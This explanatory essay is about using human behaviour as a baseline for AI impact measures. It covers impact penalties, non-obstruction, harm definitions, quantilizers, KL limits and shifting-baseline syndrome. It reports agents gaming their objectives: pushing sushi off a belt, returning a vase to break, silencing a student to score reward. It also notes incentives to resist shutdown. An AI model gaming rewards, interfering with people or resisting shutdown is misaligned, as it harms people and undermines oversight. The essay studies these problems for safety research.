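# Human behaviour as a moving baseline for judging the impact of AI

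## How human behaviour is used to judge an AI's impact

An impact measure is a rule that scores how much an AI's action changes the world, or people's ability to reach their goals, relative to a baseline. AI safety researchers developed these measures because designers can usually specify an AI's task but can hardly list everything it should leave alone while doing it. The baseline is the state or behaviour with which the measure compares the action's outcome. In most technical proposals, it is a world in which the AI does nothing. It can also be a human baseline, which is what people do or achieve in the relevant situation. Human baselines are intuitive and often easy to observe, but they can move, because people who have an AI to rely on may change what they do.

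A city might license a navigation assistant on the condition that it leaves travellers no worse off than they would be on their own. The condition matters because the assistant can relieve the main roads by sending some drivers down slower ones. If a driver without the assistant crosses town in 40 minutes, that time is the baseline, and the impact measure is the number of minutes by which an assisted trip exceeds it. The impact threshold is the largest departure from the baseline that the rules allow the AI to cause. Here it is zero, though a more lenient city could set it at two minutes. The 40-minute baseline holds only as long as drivers can find their own way through town.

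### The impact penalty

Most of the technical work concerns reinforcement learning, a method in which an AI system (the agent) learns to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. If the reward covers only the task, the agent has no reason to avoid causing damage while doing it. The usual example is a robot that breaks a vase while taking the shortest path across a room. In an interview with the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, described a side effect as an impact on the environment that the agent does not need for its objective. Breaking the vase is a side effect in this sense because the robot could have crossed the room by going round it.

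Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a formula that covers most of the proposals:

R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, b(s₀, sₜ₋₁, t))

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time step t, and R_spec is the reward the designer wrote down. The baseline b is the state the world would be in under some "default" or "safe" course of conduct. A designer can compute it from the initial state s₀ and the time elapsed, or from the previous state, sₜ₋₁. The function d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline. The agent maximises R_spec minus this distance multiplied by λ, a weight that is zero or greater.

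In the navigation case, R_spec might reward easing congestion, while d counts the minutes a driver loses compared with the 40-minute trip. Suppose a detour earns 3 points for easing congestion and adds 2 minutes to the trip. An assistant with λ = 1 scores the detour at 3 − 2 = 1 and recommends it, while one with λ = 2 scores it at 3 − 4 = −1 and does not.

Although the formula contains a penalty and no explicit threshold, Lindner and colleagues explain that λ can act as a Lagrange multiplier, meaning that at the right value, the agent with the penalty arrives at the same solution as an agent that maximises its reward under a fixed limit. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prefer the penalty because it is more flexible. A strict rule against making the initial state unreachable would stop a robot from ever cooking an omelette,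 since that requires breaking eggs. A penalty can be large enough to stop the robot from walking through a vase to save a few seconds, but small enough that the large reward for the omelette still outweighs it.

Finding a suitable λ is difficult. Designers tend to start with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent begins to work. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers it in fixed steps may skip the useful range, so that the agent goes straight from doing nothing to acting unsafely. Krakovna told AXRP that a workable range existed in one of her small test environments, but that it was unclear whether this would hold in more complex ones. Even a well-chosen λ does not make up for a badly chosen b, because the penalty measures only distance from the baseline.

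### Three baselines and their faults

The simplest candidate for b is the state of the world when the agent began, called the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues show its flaw in a simulated restaurant laid out as a grid. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry customer eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. But once the customer eats the dish, some states that were reachable at the start no longer are. The starting-state baseline penalises the agent as if it had caused this loss, so the agent learns to push the sushi off the belt.

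Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. In the wider world, an agent with the same incentive might try to control its surroundings to stop people from changing anything, which could be much worse than a missed lunch. The navigation assistant would be held responsible for every road the council closed after launch day.

The inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere. It compares the present with how the world would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start, and in that world the customer eats the sushi too. The idea goes back to *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), which uses as its baseline the world in which the AI is never successfully turned on. In the paper's example, a signal has to pass along a wire to start the AI, and the AI has low impact if the world in which the signal arrives is "not too dissimilar" from the world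 in which something blocks it.

Later work mostly defines inaction instead as an agent running but choosing a "do nothing" action at every step. Lindner and colleagues note that the two definitions are not equivalent, since an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. The difference may be large when that environment includes people. For example, a driver whose assistant is on but silent could take the silence as advice to go straight, while a driver who has never owned one would look at the signs.

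The characteristic fault of the inaction baseline is offsetting, where the agent undoes the effect of its own action. In a second test by Krakovna and colleagues, the conveyor belt carries a vase that will fall and break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. After collecting the reward, the agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt.

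One answer is that the fault lies in the reward. If the agent received reward for every moment the vase was intact, it would have no reason to destroy it, and Krakovna told AXRP that she had come to favour this kind of solution. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after its work is done has a reason to resist shutdown.

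Inaction since the start also becomes harder to use as a baseline over time. Krakovna observed in the same interview that if an agent acts continuously, the world in which it never acted becomes "more and more different" from the present one, until comparing them hardly seems relevant. Naiff and Goel (2023) warn in *Low-impact agency* that an agent that tries to reverse changes it made long ago may hurt people who have since made decisions based on those changes. For example, after ten years of a navigation assistant, families may have bought houses on streets that it keeps quiet. Restoring the traffic pattern the city would have had without the assistant would reduce the penalty but harm those families.

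Alex Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. At each step, it compares the current state with the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each change counts once, when the agent makes it. From the next step onwards, the change is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it.

This means the simple form of the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, so there is little to penalise. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. The standard fix is an inaction rollout, which is a prediction of how events would unfold if the agent did nothing further. It is run once from the state after the action and once from the baseline state. The vase breaks in the first prediction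 and survives in the second, so the agent is penalised for the difference when it acts.

Rollouts leave another gap. In the door example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and wind through the open door will later knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door behind it. For this reason Krakovna gave up her earlier preference for the stepwise baseline. The baseline is still in use, for example in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which adopts it on the grounds that it does not penalise an agent several times for a single action, or at all for inaction. Krakovna said in the interview that every existing candidate is unsatisfying and that an elegant answer may not exist.

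Forgetting is also a delayed effect. A stepwise baseline compares each day's trip with the assistant to one on which the assistant stops giving directions that morning. Travellers who have stopped learning the streets would do badly on the trip without directions, and the measure counts that poor performance as normal. A rollout would detect at most the small amount of forgetting that one more day of directions adds.

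### People as the default

The inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is harmless. This is usually true for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving a car on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent stops steering at whatever moment the comparison is made, and Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car about to enter a curve. Using the initial state as the baseline does not necessarily help either, because the agent may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already at speed. Outside a simulation, it is often unclear what "nothing" would be. For a navigation assistant, it could mean showing a blank screen, repeating the last instruction or never having been in the car.

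Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a default policy known to be safe, but add that this takes a lot of time and is not always feasible. They regard safe baselines for continuous control tasks as an open problem. For many such tasks, one candidate is the behaviour of the person who would otherwise do the job. A human driver stays in lane and slows down before a bend, and a traveller without an assistant reads the signs or asks somebody. "What a person would have done" gives b a value in situations where something has to happen, and one can estimate it by watching people, without first working out the ideal action.

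The human default is not necessarily a safe policy. People crash cars, and an AI that crashes them at the same rate will not exceed its threshold. A baseline is meant to separate the AI's effects from what would have happened anyway, and it can do so even when those outcomes are bad. The baseline also depends on which people and which conduct count as "ordinary", a word with several incompatible meanings.

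A human baseline can refer to what people do or to the results they get. An assistant that finds a better road is penalised if the baseline is the route the traveller would have chosen, but not if it is the time at which the traveller would have arrived. The second baseline is closer to what the city wanted when it wrote its condition, but it requires a way to measure how well people can achieve their goals.

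### Comparing what people can achieve with the AI on and off

Two well-known definitions of d already use the language of goals and options. The first is relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues:

d(sₜ, b) = average over all states s of max(reach(b, s) − reach(sₜ, s), 0)

The quantity reach(x, s) lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the more reliably and quickly the agent can get from state x to state s. The measure adds up what has become harder to reach and ignores what has become easier, so breaking a hundred vases counts as more impact than breaking one. The second definition, attainable utility, from Turner and colleagues, replaces the list of states with a set of reward functions r. It takes the average of |Vᵣ(b) − Vᵣ(sₜ)|, where Vᵣ is the most reward the agent could collect from a given state if r were its goal. Because of the absolute value, gains in the agent's abilities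 count as impact just as losses do.

Both definitions concern the agent's own options. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) mainly criticise earlier impact measures for recording what an agent's actions foreclose from the agent's perspective, without measuring human capability. Some earlier work had partly taken other people into account. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau, Ngo and colleagues (2020) argue that a broken vase matters because somebody may later set a task that needs it. *Be Considerate* (2021) gives agents a term for the future welfare and agency of others in the environment, with an adjustable weight between self and others.

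Turner made the comparison about people outright in 2020, with a condition he called non-obstruction. The setting is a game between a human and an AI, in which the human first decides whether to switch the AI on. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals S if switching it on does not reduce what the human can achieve for any goal in the set:

V_P(on | pol(P), π_AI) ≥ V_P(off | pol(P), π_AI) for every goal P in S

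In this inequality, P is a goal, expressed as a function that assigns a payoff to each way the game can end. The term pol(P) is the plan the human would follow to pursue P, and π_AI is the AI's policy, its rule for choosing actions. V_P is the payoff, measured by P, that the human can expect from that plan. The AI's impact on a goal is the left side minus the right side. Turner allows for a small shortfall, which serves as an impact threshold, so that trivial losses do not count. He also limits the comparison to a reasonable period, such as a year.

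The inequality has to hold for every goal, which is much stricter than requiring it to hold on average. The following table applies it to the navigation assistant, with invented figures for the share of a traveller's attempts that succeed.

| Goal | Assistant off | Assistant on | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get to work on time | 80% | 95% | +15 |
| Reach a hospital within 20 minutes | 70% | 90% | +20 |
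| Walk through the old town undisturbed by traffic | 90% | 60% | −30 |

The average success rate rises from 80% to just under 82%. The assistant is nevertheless obstructive with respect to these three goals, because it sends diverted cars through the old town, which makes things worse for people who like to walk there. If the third goal were removed from the set, the assistant would pass. The judgement therefore depends largely on the choice of S, and Turner excludes goals he considers silly, such as the goal that nobody should ever activate an AI.

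The reason to check many goals is that designers do not know exactly what people want or will want later. If they misjudge it, an AI that leaves people able to pursue many different aims does less damage. Turner used this argument to explain the value of corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it and does not manipulate them. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) later included non-obstruction in a formal analysis of how people can keep control of advanced systems.

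Several objections concern the right-hand side. If people were about to suffer a catastrophe anyway, V_P(off) would be close to zero and almost any AI would satisfy the condition, including one that caused its own catastrophe. Turner accepts this objection. Another is that people who found the AI switched off might start a similar one, so "off" would mean "on" with a delay. Turner replies that the off side should be read with some common sense, as what people would manage if they tried to reach their goals by their own powers for a limited time, say a month. On this reading, the comparison uses unaided behaviour, which is what people do without AI, rather than assisted behaviour, which is what they do with the AI tools they normally use.

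It also makes the measurement depend on how skilled those people are. The plan pol(P) is the best that a human can manage, given what they know and can do. Turner remarks that if people were far more intelligent, even a powerful AI with hostile goals might hardly reduce what they could achieve. Ordinary differences in ability matter too. A traveller who knows the town has a high V_P(off), so an assistant must be good to match it, while a mediocre assistant is enough for a traveller who cannot read a map.

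The definition keeps pol fixed while comparing the AI being on with it being off. This is reasonable when deciding whether to switch on a new AI, since both sides of the inequality involve the same people. It gives little guidance on how to repeat the test once those people have used the AI for years and their plans have changed.

Heitzig and Potham partly account for such changes. They score a person's capability for each possible goal as the probability of attaining it, discounted for delay, and combine the scores over all goals into a measure of that person's power in bits. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of k separate goals they choose has a power of log₂ k, so four such goals give 2 bits. The probabilities come from a model of how people with limited rationality behave given their goals, and this behaviour can depend on the AI's past actions. Their AI tries to increase human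 power over the long run and does not need an off state for comparison, so a loss of skill can show up as a loss of power if the model of behaviour includes it. The result is only as good as that model, which they take as given, leaving estimation at scale and empirical tests to a companion paper.

When a test compares results with the assistant on and off, it matters when the city measures the results with it off. In the assistant's first year, the city would be measuring drivers who learned the streets before it arrived. If the city repeats the test in the tenth year, many of the drivers may never have learned the streets, so an assistant that has not improved could pass more easily than it did at the start.

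## What "ordinary human behaviour" can mean

Before the city can repeat its test of the navigation assistant, it has to settle what counts as ordinary behaviour for a traveller. The phrase has at least five meanings:

- Common practice is what people in a given situation do most often at the time of measurement, whether or not they use AI.
- Unaided behaviour is what the same people do, or achieve, when they have to manage without AI.
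- Assisted behaviour is what they do with the AI tools they normally use.
- Expected behaviour is what the other people involved predict they will do.
- The norm is what a rule says they should do. The rule may be a law, a professional guideline or an unwritten custom.

An observer can estimate the first three by counting how often people take each action. They differ only in whether the observer counts everybody, people working without AI, or people working with it. Expected behaviour is other people's estimate of such a count, and it can be wrong. A norm does not depend on how often people follow it. For example, a speed limit stays in force even if every driver breaks it.

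AI can change all five, though at different speeds. Assisted behaviour can change overnight when a supplier updates the tool, without users learning or forgetting anything. Common practice switches from unaided to assisted behaviour when about half of people use AI, and the switch can be abrupt. For example, if 40% of a country's radiologists read scans with AI, the most common practice is still to read without it, but at 60% it is to read with it.

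Unaided behaviour probably changes more slowly. It shifts as people lose practice and as newcomers train with the tool from the start, and a profession takes decades to replace all its members. How quickly expectations change is harder to guess. They lag when people do not know that an AI is being used, but they can also get ahead of the facts, as when a patient wrongly assumes that an AI has checked a scan. Written norms stay the same for years and then change all at once when a legislature or professional body revises them. Unwritten norms tend to follow practice, and their changes have no clear date.

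### A radiologist and a driver

Suppose a hospital's radiologists have worked with an AI tool for ten years, and the hospital is now considering a new system that finds 84 of every 100 tumours on its own. Suppose also that an automated car keeps to the legal limit of 50 km/h on a 10-kilometre road where most drivers travel at 60. Drivers stuck behind it need 12 minutes instead of 10. The table compares both systems with each meaning of "ordinary", using invented figures.

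| Baseline | Tumours radiologists find, per 100 | New system, at 84 | Drivers' speed | Delay behind the automated car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common practice | 92 | 8 fewer | 60 km/h | 2 minutes |
| Unaided behaviour | 78 | 6 more | 60 km/h | 2 minutes |
| Assisted behaviour | 92 | 8 fewer | 50 km/h | none |
| Expected behaviour | 95 | 11 fewer | 60 km/h from a person, 50 km/h from an automated car | 2 minutes or none |
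| Norm | 85 | 1 fewer | 50 km/h | none |

Common practice and assisted behaviour are the same for the radiologists because almost all of them use the tool. The two differ for drivers because only a minority of cars have a device that holds them to the speed limit. The new system does better than the radiologists only when they work unaided, and even this result depends on the date of the comparison. If radiologists found 85 tumours unaided ten years ago, before the first tool arrived, the same system would have found one fewer than they did. The professional standard of 85 dates from that time and has not changed.

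A norm can change before common practice does. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a recommendation by the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland that the driver of a self-driving car should not be legally responsible for crashes. According to the paper, manufacturers turned this into a standard under which the person at the wheel does not have to pay attention and has 10 seconds to take over if the car needs help. The rules then required less of a driver, while most people were still doing all their own driving.

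### Other drivers "going comatose"

Krakovna argued about the driving case in 2020 with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, in comments on *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode with Shah as a guest. They were discussing how to measure one agent's impact on a person, and Krakovna suggested the stepwise inaction baseline. Shah replied that on a road this means comparing the other drivers with drivers "going comatose". That would cause crashes and an enormous traffic jam, so by this measure everyone who merely keeps driving would have a huge impact on everyone else.

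Shah proposed using expected behaviour as the baseline instead. People expect other drivers to drive normally, so normal driving has roughly no impact, while a driver who actually fell unconscious and caused an accident would have a large impact. The two baselines agree about stealing a wallet or stepping on someone's toes, because people do not usually expect a particular stranger to do either.

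Krakovna's answer was to begin the inaction earlier, so that the other driver never leaves the garage. Shah objected that it is unclear where a human's inaction should begin, whereas an episode in reinforcement learning has a definite start. Shah also objected that if nobody else had ever set out, the roads would always be empty, so other traffic would constantly count as having an impact on a driver by preventing them from driving at 120 miles an hour.

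Krakovna pointed out that an expectation is also a counterfactual, since someone has to model how the world would have gone if it had met the expectation. Using expectations also requires a lot of information from people, who may not have a single expectation to report. For example, someone surprised by a friend's behaviour may also feel that they should have seen it coming. Shah largely agreed. He was offering a way to predict what people would call impactful, and had no strong view on whether it would work as a penalty to prevent catastrophes.

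This limit matters when expectations change. If automated cars often stopped suddenly in the lane because their software was uncertain about the road ahead, drivers would learn to expect it. Each stop would then have less impact by Shah's standard, though it would hold up traffic for just as long. That may well be right as an account of how people feel, but a city that wanted to limit delays would need a different baseline.

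### Two senses of "normal"

The five meanings are easy to confuse because the word "normal" covers most of them. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) separates three related ideas. A default is what people assume when they have no further information, such as that a bird can fly. A typical feature is both frequent in a type and characteristic of it. "Normal" can be statistical, meaning close to the average or the most frequent case, or prescriptive, meaning that something conforms to a rule. Prescriptive rules include moral rules, laws, company policies, and standards for how a heart or an engine is supposed to work.

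Common practice, unaided behaviour and assisted behaviour describe what people typically do, while the norm is what they should do. Expected behaviour can be either. "I expect the radiologist to look at the scan" may be a prediction or a demand. Once radiologists begin to sign off the AI's findings without looking, the prediction becomes less accurate, but the demand may still be reasonable.

Halpern and Hitchcock are interested in these distinctions because they affect what people call a cause. In one of their examples, a homeowner goes on holiday, the neighbour does not water the flowers, and the flowers die. They would have survived if the neighbour had watered them or if it had rained. Philosophers disagree about whether the neighbour's omission caused the flowers to die. Halpern and Hitchcock argue that such disagreements arise because people can agree on what depends on what but differ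 in how normal they consider each possible course of events. They cite experiments by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, who found that people more readily call an action a cause if it breaks a policy.

If this is right, a change in practice can alter who gets the blame. As long as radiologists normally look at every scan, people will tend to name a radiologist's failure to look as the cause of a missed tumour. Once hardly any radiologists look, people may name the software or bad luck instead.

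The two senses also influence each other. Halpern and Hitchcock think that when people lack statistics on what others do, they often reason from what others ought to do instead. The reverse also happens. Less than a century ago, schools often forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, as if the majority's habit were a rule. An AI that changes what most people do could change their idea of what is proper in the same way, without anyone having argued for the new rule.

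Halpern and Hitchcock nevertheless put both senses into one ranking. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) criticises this and proposes expressing statistical normality as ordinary probabilities and keeping norms separate. For a human baseline, this separation lets a reviewer record both that 70% of radiologists now sign off without looking and that the guideline still requires them to look. With a single ranking, the reviewer would have to decide which of these facts makes a practice normal.

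Krakovna thinks an impact baseline should be statistical. In the discussion below her 2020 post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, published under the name Vika, she explained that the baseline represents what happens by default. Specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment, which impact measures are designed to avoid. A baseline based on the norm would change less often, but it would usually need that input. Whether a norm that has changed under the influence of AI should count at all is a separate problem.

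### How the default decides what counts as harm

Accounts of harm have to compare an outcome with something, and the choice can reverse the verdict. Beckers and colleagues use a default utility, d, a level of well-being below which a person can count as harmed. Utilities run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. An action harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The utility of the outcome is lower than d.
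2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not actually have led to something even worse.

Their simplest illustration is a customer who decides not to tip a waiter. In the United States, waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, so d is the utility of receiving one, and the customer has harmed the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, d is the utility of going without, so the customer has not harmed the waiter, even though the customer's action and the waiter's loss are the same.

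A default can also come from habit. If Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, he does not harm Robin. But if Batman is a professional golfer, Robin is his caddy, and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every season, Robin has reason to count on them. Receiving clubs is now the default, so Batman harms Robin by keeping them. By the same reasoning, patients who have had ten years of AI-assisted readings could say that a hospital harms them by going back to unaided ones. So a change in the default can make a test stricter as well as looser.

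Beckers and colleagues give their own example of a missed tumour, in which a hospital uses a system that is more accurate overall than human readers but overlooks an operable tumour, and the patient dies. Even if the hospital and the patient's family agree that a human would probably have caught it, the hospital may argue that using the system is the best policy, and that the outcome should be compared only with others possible under that policy. The paper treats this as a dispute about the default. But the family's argument also depends on human readers being able to find such a tumour. After years of AI assistance, they might miss it too, and the family would then lose its argument even though the system is no better.

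The same weakness appears in their driving case. An automated car detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in 8 seconds. Its rules allow the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence instead and injures him. If the default is that Bob stays unhurt, the car has harmed him, though not strictly, because the only alternative in its programming was to do nothing, which would have injured him more severely. Bob replies that the car had a third option, which was to alert him so that he could swerve round the obstacle unhurt. If he could have done so, the harm is strict. His claim therefore depends on how well he drives unaided. A driver who had let the car drive for ten years might well have crashed, and so could not make the same claim.

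Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare with a default action, written ā, instead of a default level of well-being. If an agent took action a in circumstances x, with outcome y, the harm is:

h = expected value of max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

U is the person's utility, and y* is the outcome that would have followed from the default action, given everything known about the actual case. The maximum keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default.

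Their main example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero, because anyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because it kills 20% of patients and half of those would have lived without treatment.

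Now suppose a doctor gives no treatment, although the guidelines require treatment 1. The default action is then treatment 1, and the expected harm is 0.3, because half of untreated patients die and the treatment would have prevented 60% of those deaths. For a passer-by with no duty of care, the default is to do nothing, so the same omission causes no harm.

Once guidelines require AI-assisted reading, a radiologist who reads a scan unaided and misses a tumour will have harmed the patient by this definition, even if the same reading would have met the standard a few years earlier. Beckers and colleagues object that, under the definition of Richens and colleagues, an agent who performs the default action can never cause harm, even if a patient has a rare and terrible reaction to a drug the guidelines prescribe. By the same reasoning, an AI's mistakes would not count as harm if using it had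 become the default action.

Richens and colleagues answer that the right default depends on the question. Someone who asks whether the drug itself did harm should compare it with no treatment, whatever the guidelines require. They also argue that, under the definition Beckers and colleagues propose, some harmless decisions count as harms. In their counterexample, an officer does not swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sharpshooter would have fired, so the soldier would have died either way. The officer's decision is still a harm under that definition.

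Neither account has a general rule for choosing the default, and both groups regard this freedom as an advantage. It helps in analysing a single case, where the parties can state their defaults and argue about them. But when a regulator repeats a test every year, the default can change between reviews without anyone deciding to change it.

### Quantilizers

Some designers build human behaviour into how an agent chooses, so that it stays close to what people do. Jessica Taylor proposed one such design, the quantilizer, while a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives an example of the problem the quantilizer is meant to solve: an agent told to make as much money as possible on the stock market ignores whether it causes a crash.

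A quantilizer needs an estimate of utility, here profit, and a base distribution D, which gives the probability of each action when people choose. It ranks the actions by utility and keeps the best ones until their combined probability in D reaches q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to D. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth of what people do. With q = 1 it imitates them, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that people sometimes take.

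The safety guarantee follows in two steps. Because the agent spreads its choices over a share q of the base distribution, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it is among people:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Suppose each action also has a cost c(a), zero or greater, which the utility estimate leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D) / q

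A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most ten times as much harm, on average, as the people it learned from, even if nobody knows what the hidden harms are. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an online introduction, considers Taylor's optimality theorem the important part of the work. By that theorem, no other method can guarantee a better result if the designer knows only that the base policy's expected harm is bounded. The commenter also mentions a simpler method that does almost as well, which is to sample N human actions and take the best. This makes no action more than N times as likely as it was in the human behaviour.

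The bound applies only to a single choice. If an agent quantilizes three times in a row with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of actions can become 1,000 times as likely as it was among people.

When some of the human data come from people using AI, the inequality still holds, but D is no longer the distribution the designer had in mind. Suppose an ordinary trade costs other people €1 on average, so a 0.1-quantilizer costs them at most €10 per trade. If a tenth of traders later follow an AI's suggestions, and their trades cost others €11 on average, the average over all trades rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = €2, and the cap rises to €20.

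The effect on the agent's choices can be larger than the effect on the average. If the AI's suggestions are also the most profitable trades, they fill the top tenth, and the quantilizer picks nothing else. Its expected cost is then €11 per trade, which is above the old cap but well below the new one. The base distribution was supposed to exclude strategies that ordinary people would not try, but it no longer does so once some people have learned them from an AI. If that AI was itself a 0.1-quantilizer trained on the older data, a second quantilizer trained only on the AI's trades has a bound of 100 times the original human cost, because the two factors of ten multiply.

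Assistance can also make people safer. If drivers with automatic braking cause fewer accidents, including their trips in the data lowers the expected cost under D and tightens the cap.

### Imitation constraints

Most chatbot developers also hold their systems close to a model of human behaviour, using a limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single choice, the divergence of the agent's policy π from a base policy β is:

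KL(π‖β) = sum over actions a of π(a) · log(π(a) / β(a))

The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and infinite if the agent sometimes does something that the base policy, β, never does. A KL limit would therefore be a strong safeguard if β were the conduct of trusted people. In practice, β is a model that has learned to predict those people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens in that case.

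An agent can have a small divergence from a model of people and still have a large divergence from the people themselves. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but uncertainty in the model of this person leads it to give the action a probability of 1%. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person.

The main theorem concerns unprecedented events. A careful predictor must be uncertain about what people will do after such an event, and in particular it cannot rule out simple patterns of behaviour such as "do whatever brings the most reward". Cohen and colleagues prove that after such an event there is always a policy that gets nearly the maximum reward while diverging only modestly from the predictor. The bound on this divergence depends on how short a computer program can describe the event, the reward and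 a quantity related to the model's predictions. It does not depend on the amount of training data. More data only make simple unprecedented events rarer, and do so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues draw a comparison with self-driving car developers, who keep running into new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Cohen and colleagues illustrated part of the argument with an experiment in which a language model, Mixtral, played a student and an agent that started from the same model played the teacher. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. With KL divergence limited to 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which scored as neutral, and after the first few silences, staying silent used up hardly any more of the limit. Another model that compared transcripts rated the original teacher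 better than this agent 88.7% of the time. The experiment does not confirm the theorem, as they acknowledge, but it shows how little KL divergence an agent needs to switch to a simple behaviour that few real teachers would adopt.

Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any of the leading models of the people assigns it, rather than averaging over all plausible models. With high probability, its estimates are never higher than the true probabilities, so an agent that stays within a given divergence of the imitator also stays within that divergence of the people. Where the models disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. In theory, this could prevent an agent from doing X as long as the demonstrators never attempt X, but nobody yet has a practical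 way to compute the imitator.

AI-assisted data can break this condition. Suppose that X is signing off a day's scans based on the AI's output without looking at them, and that no radiologist working unaided ever does this. An agent that does X has an infinite divergence from the unaided radiologists, so any finite limit forbids X. Then the hospital adds records from radiologists who use the tool, and somebody does X on one working day in a thousand. An agent that copies only those days has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, from the people in the data. A limit of 10 nats per day would allow it to do X every day. The theorem still holds, and the agent is as close to its demonstrators as the theorem guarantees.

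Designers can avoid this by choosing demonstrators who never do X, with or without a tool. That is all Cohen and colleagues require, since they need to trust people only to avoid the particular outcomes at stake. But the pessimistic imitator also depends on people after training, whenever it asks for help. If a radiologist consults an AI before answering, the answer enters the data as human behaviour.

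## Shifting-baseline syndrome in ecology and how far the comparison holds

A human baseline that moves slowly can move a long way before anyone notices. For three decades, ecologists have studied a similar problem called shifting-baseline syndrome, in which each generation accepts as normal the already depleted state it first knew.

The term comes from a one-page essay that the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly published in 1995. Pauly recalled in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* that the journal's editor wanted an essay, "anything", to fill the space left by a contributor who had failed to deliver.

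### Pauly's argument

Pauly argued that his fellow fisheries scientists take the stock sizes and mix of species at the start of their careers as the baseline for judging later changes. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk further, but the newcomers take these smaller stocks as their baseline. The profession therefore gets used to the gradual disappearance of species and sets its recovery targets too low.

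Suppose a stock of 1,000 tonnes shrinks by 30% during each scientist's career. The first scientist sees it fall to 700 tonnes, the second to 490, and the third to 343. Each correctly reports a 30% loss over their career, but the stock has shrunk by about two-thirds across all three.

In 2009, Papworth and colleagues distinguished two ways people lose knowledge of past conditions. In generational amnesia, younger people do not know what things were like before their time because older people have not passed the knowledge on. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change forget it and believe that things were always as they are now.

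Papworth and colleagues also set two conditions for claiming that the syndrome is present. The environment must really have changed, and the changes people perceive must be consistent with the data. If both hold and younger and older people differ in their perceptions, generational amnesia is a plausible explanation. Without these checks, a researcher could mistake nostalgia for accurate memory, since older people sometimes "remember" a decline that never happened.

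### How strong the evidence is

In a well-known field study, Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) surveyed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply over 60 years. Asked what had once been plentiful but was now depleted, the oldest generation listed five times as many species as the youngest did, and four times as many places to fish. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large species had ever been common, even though some of their older colleagues remembered it.

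Career length explains part of this gap, because someone who has fished for 50 years has had more chances of an exceptional day and has seen more sites fail. But career length does not explain why young fishers were unaware that large fish had once been common. Separate evidence also indicates that the decline was real. According to Scripps' *Study Reveals Impacts of Fisheries on Gulf of California Coastal Marine Ecosystems*, sharks and several kinds of grouper were among the most important catches in the 1970s but had become rare by 2000.

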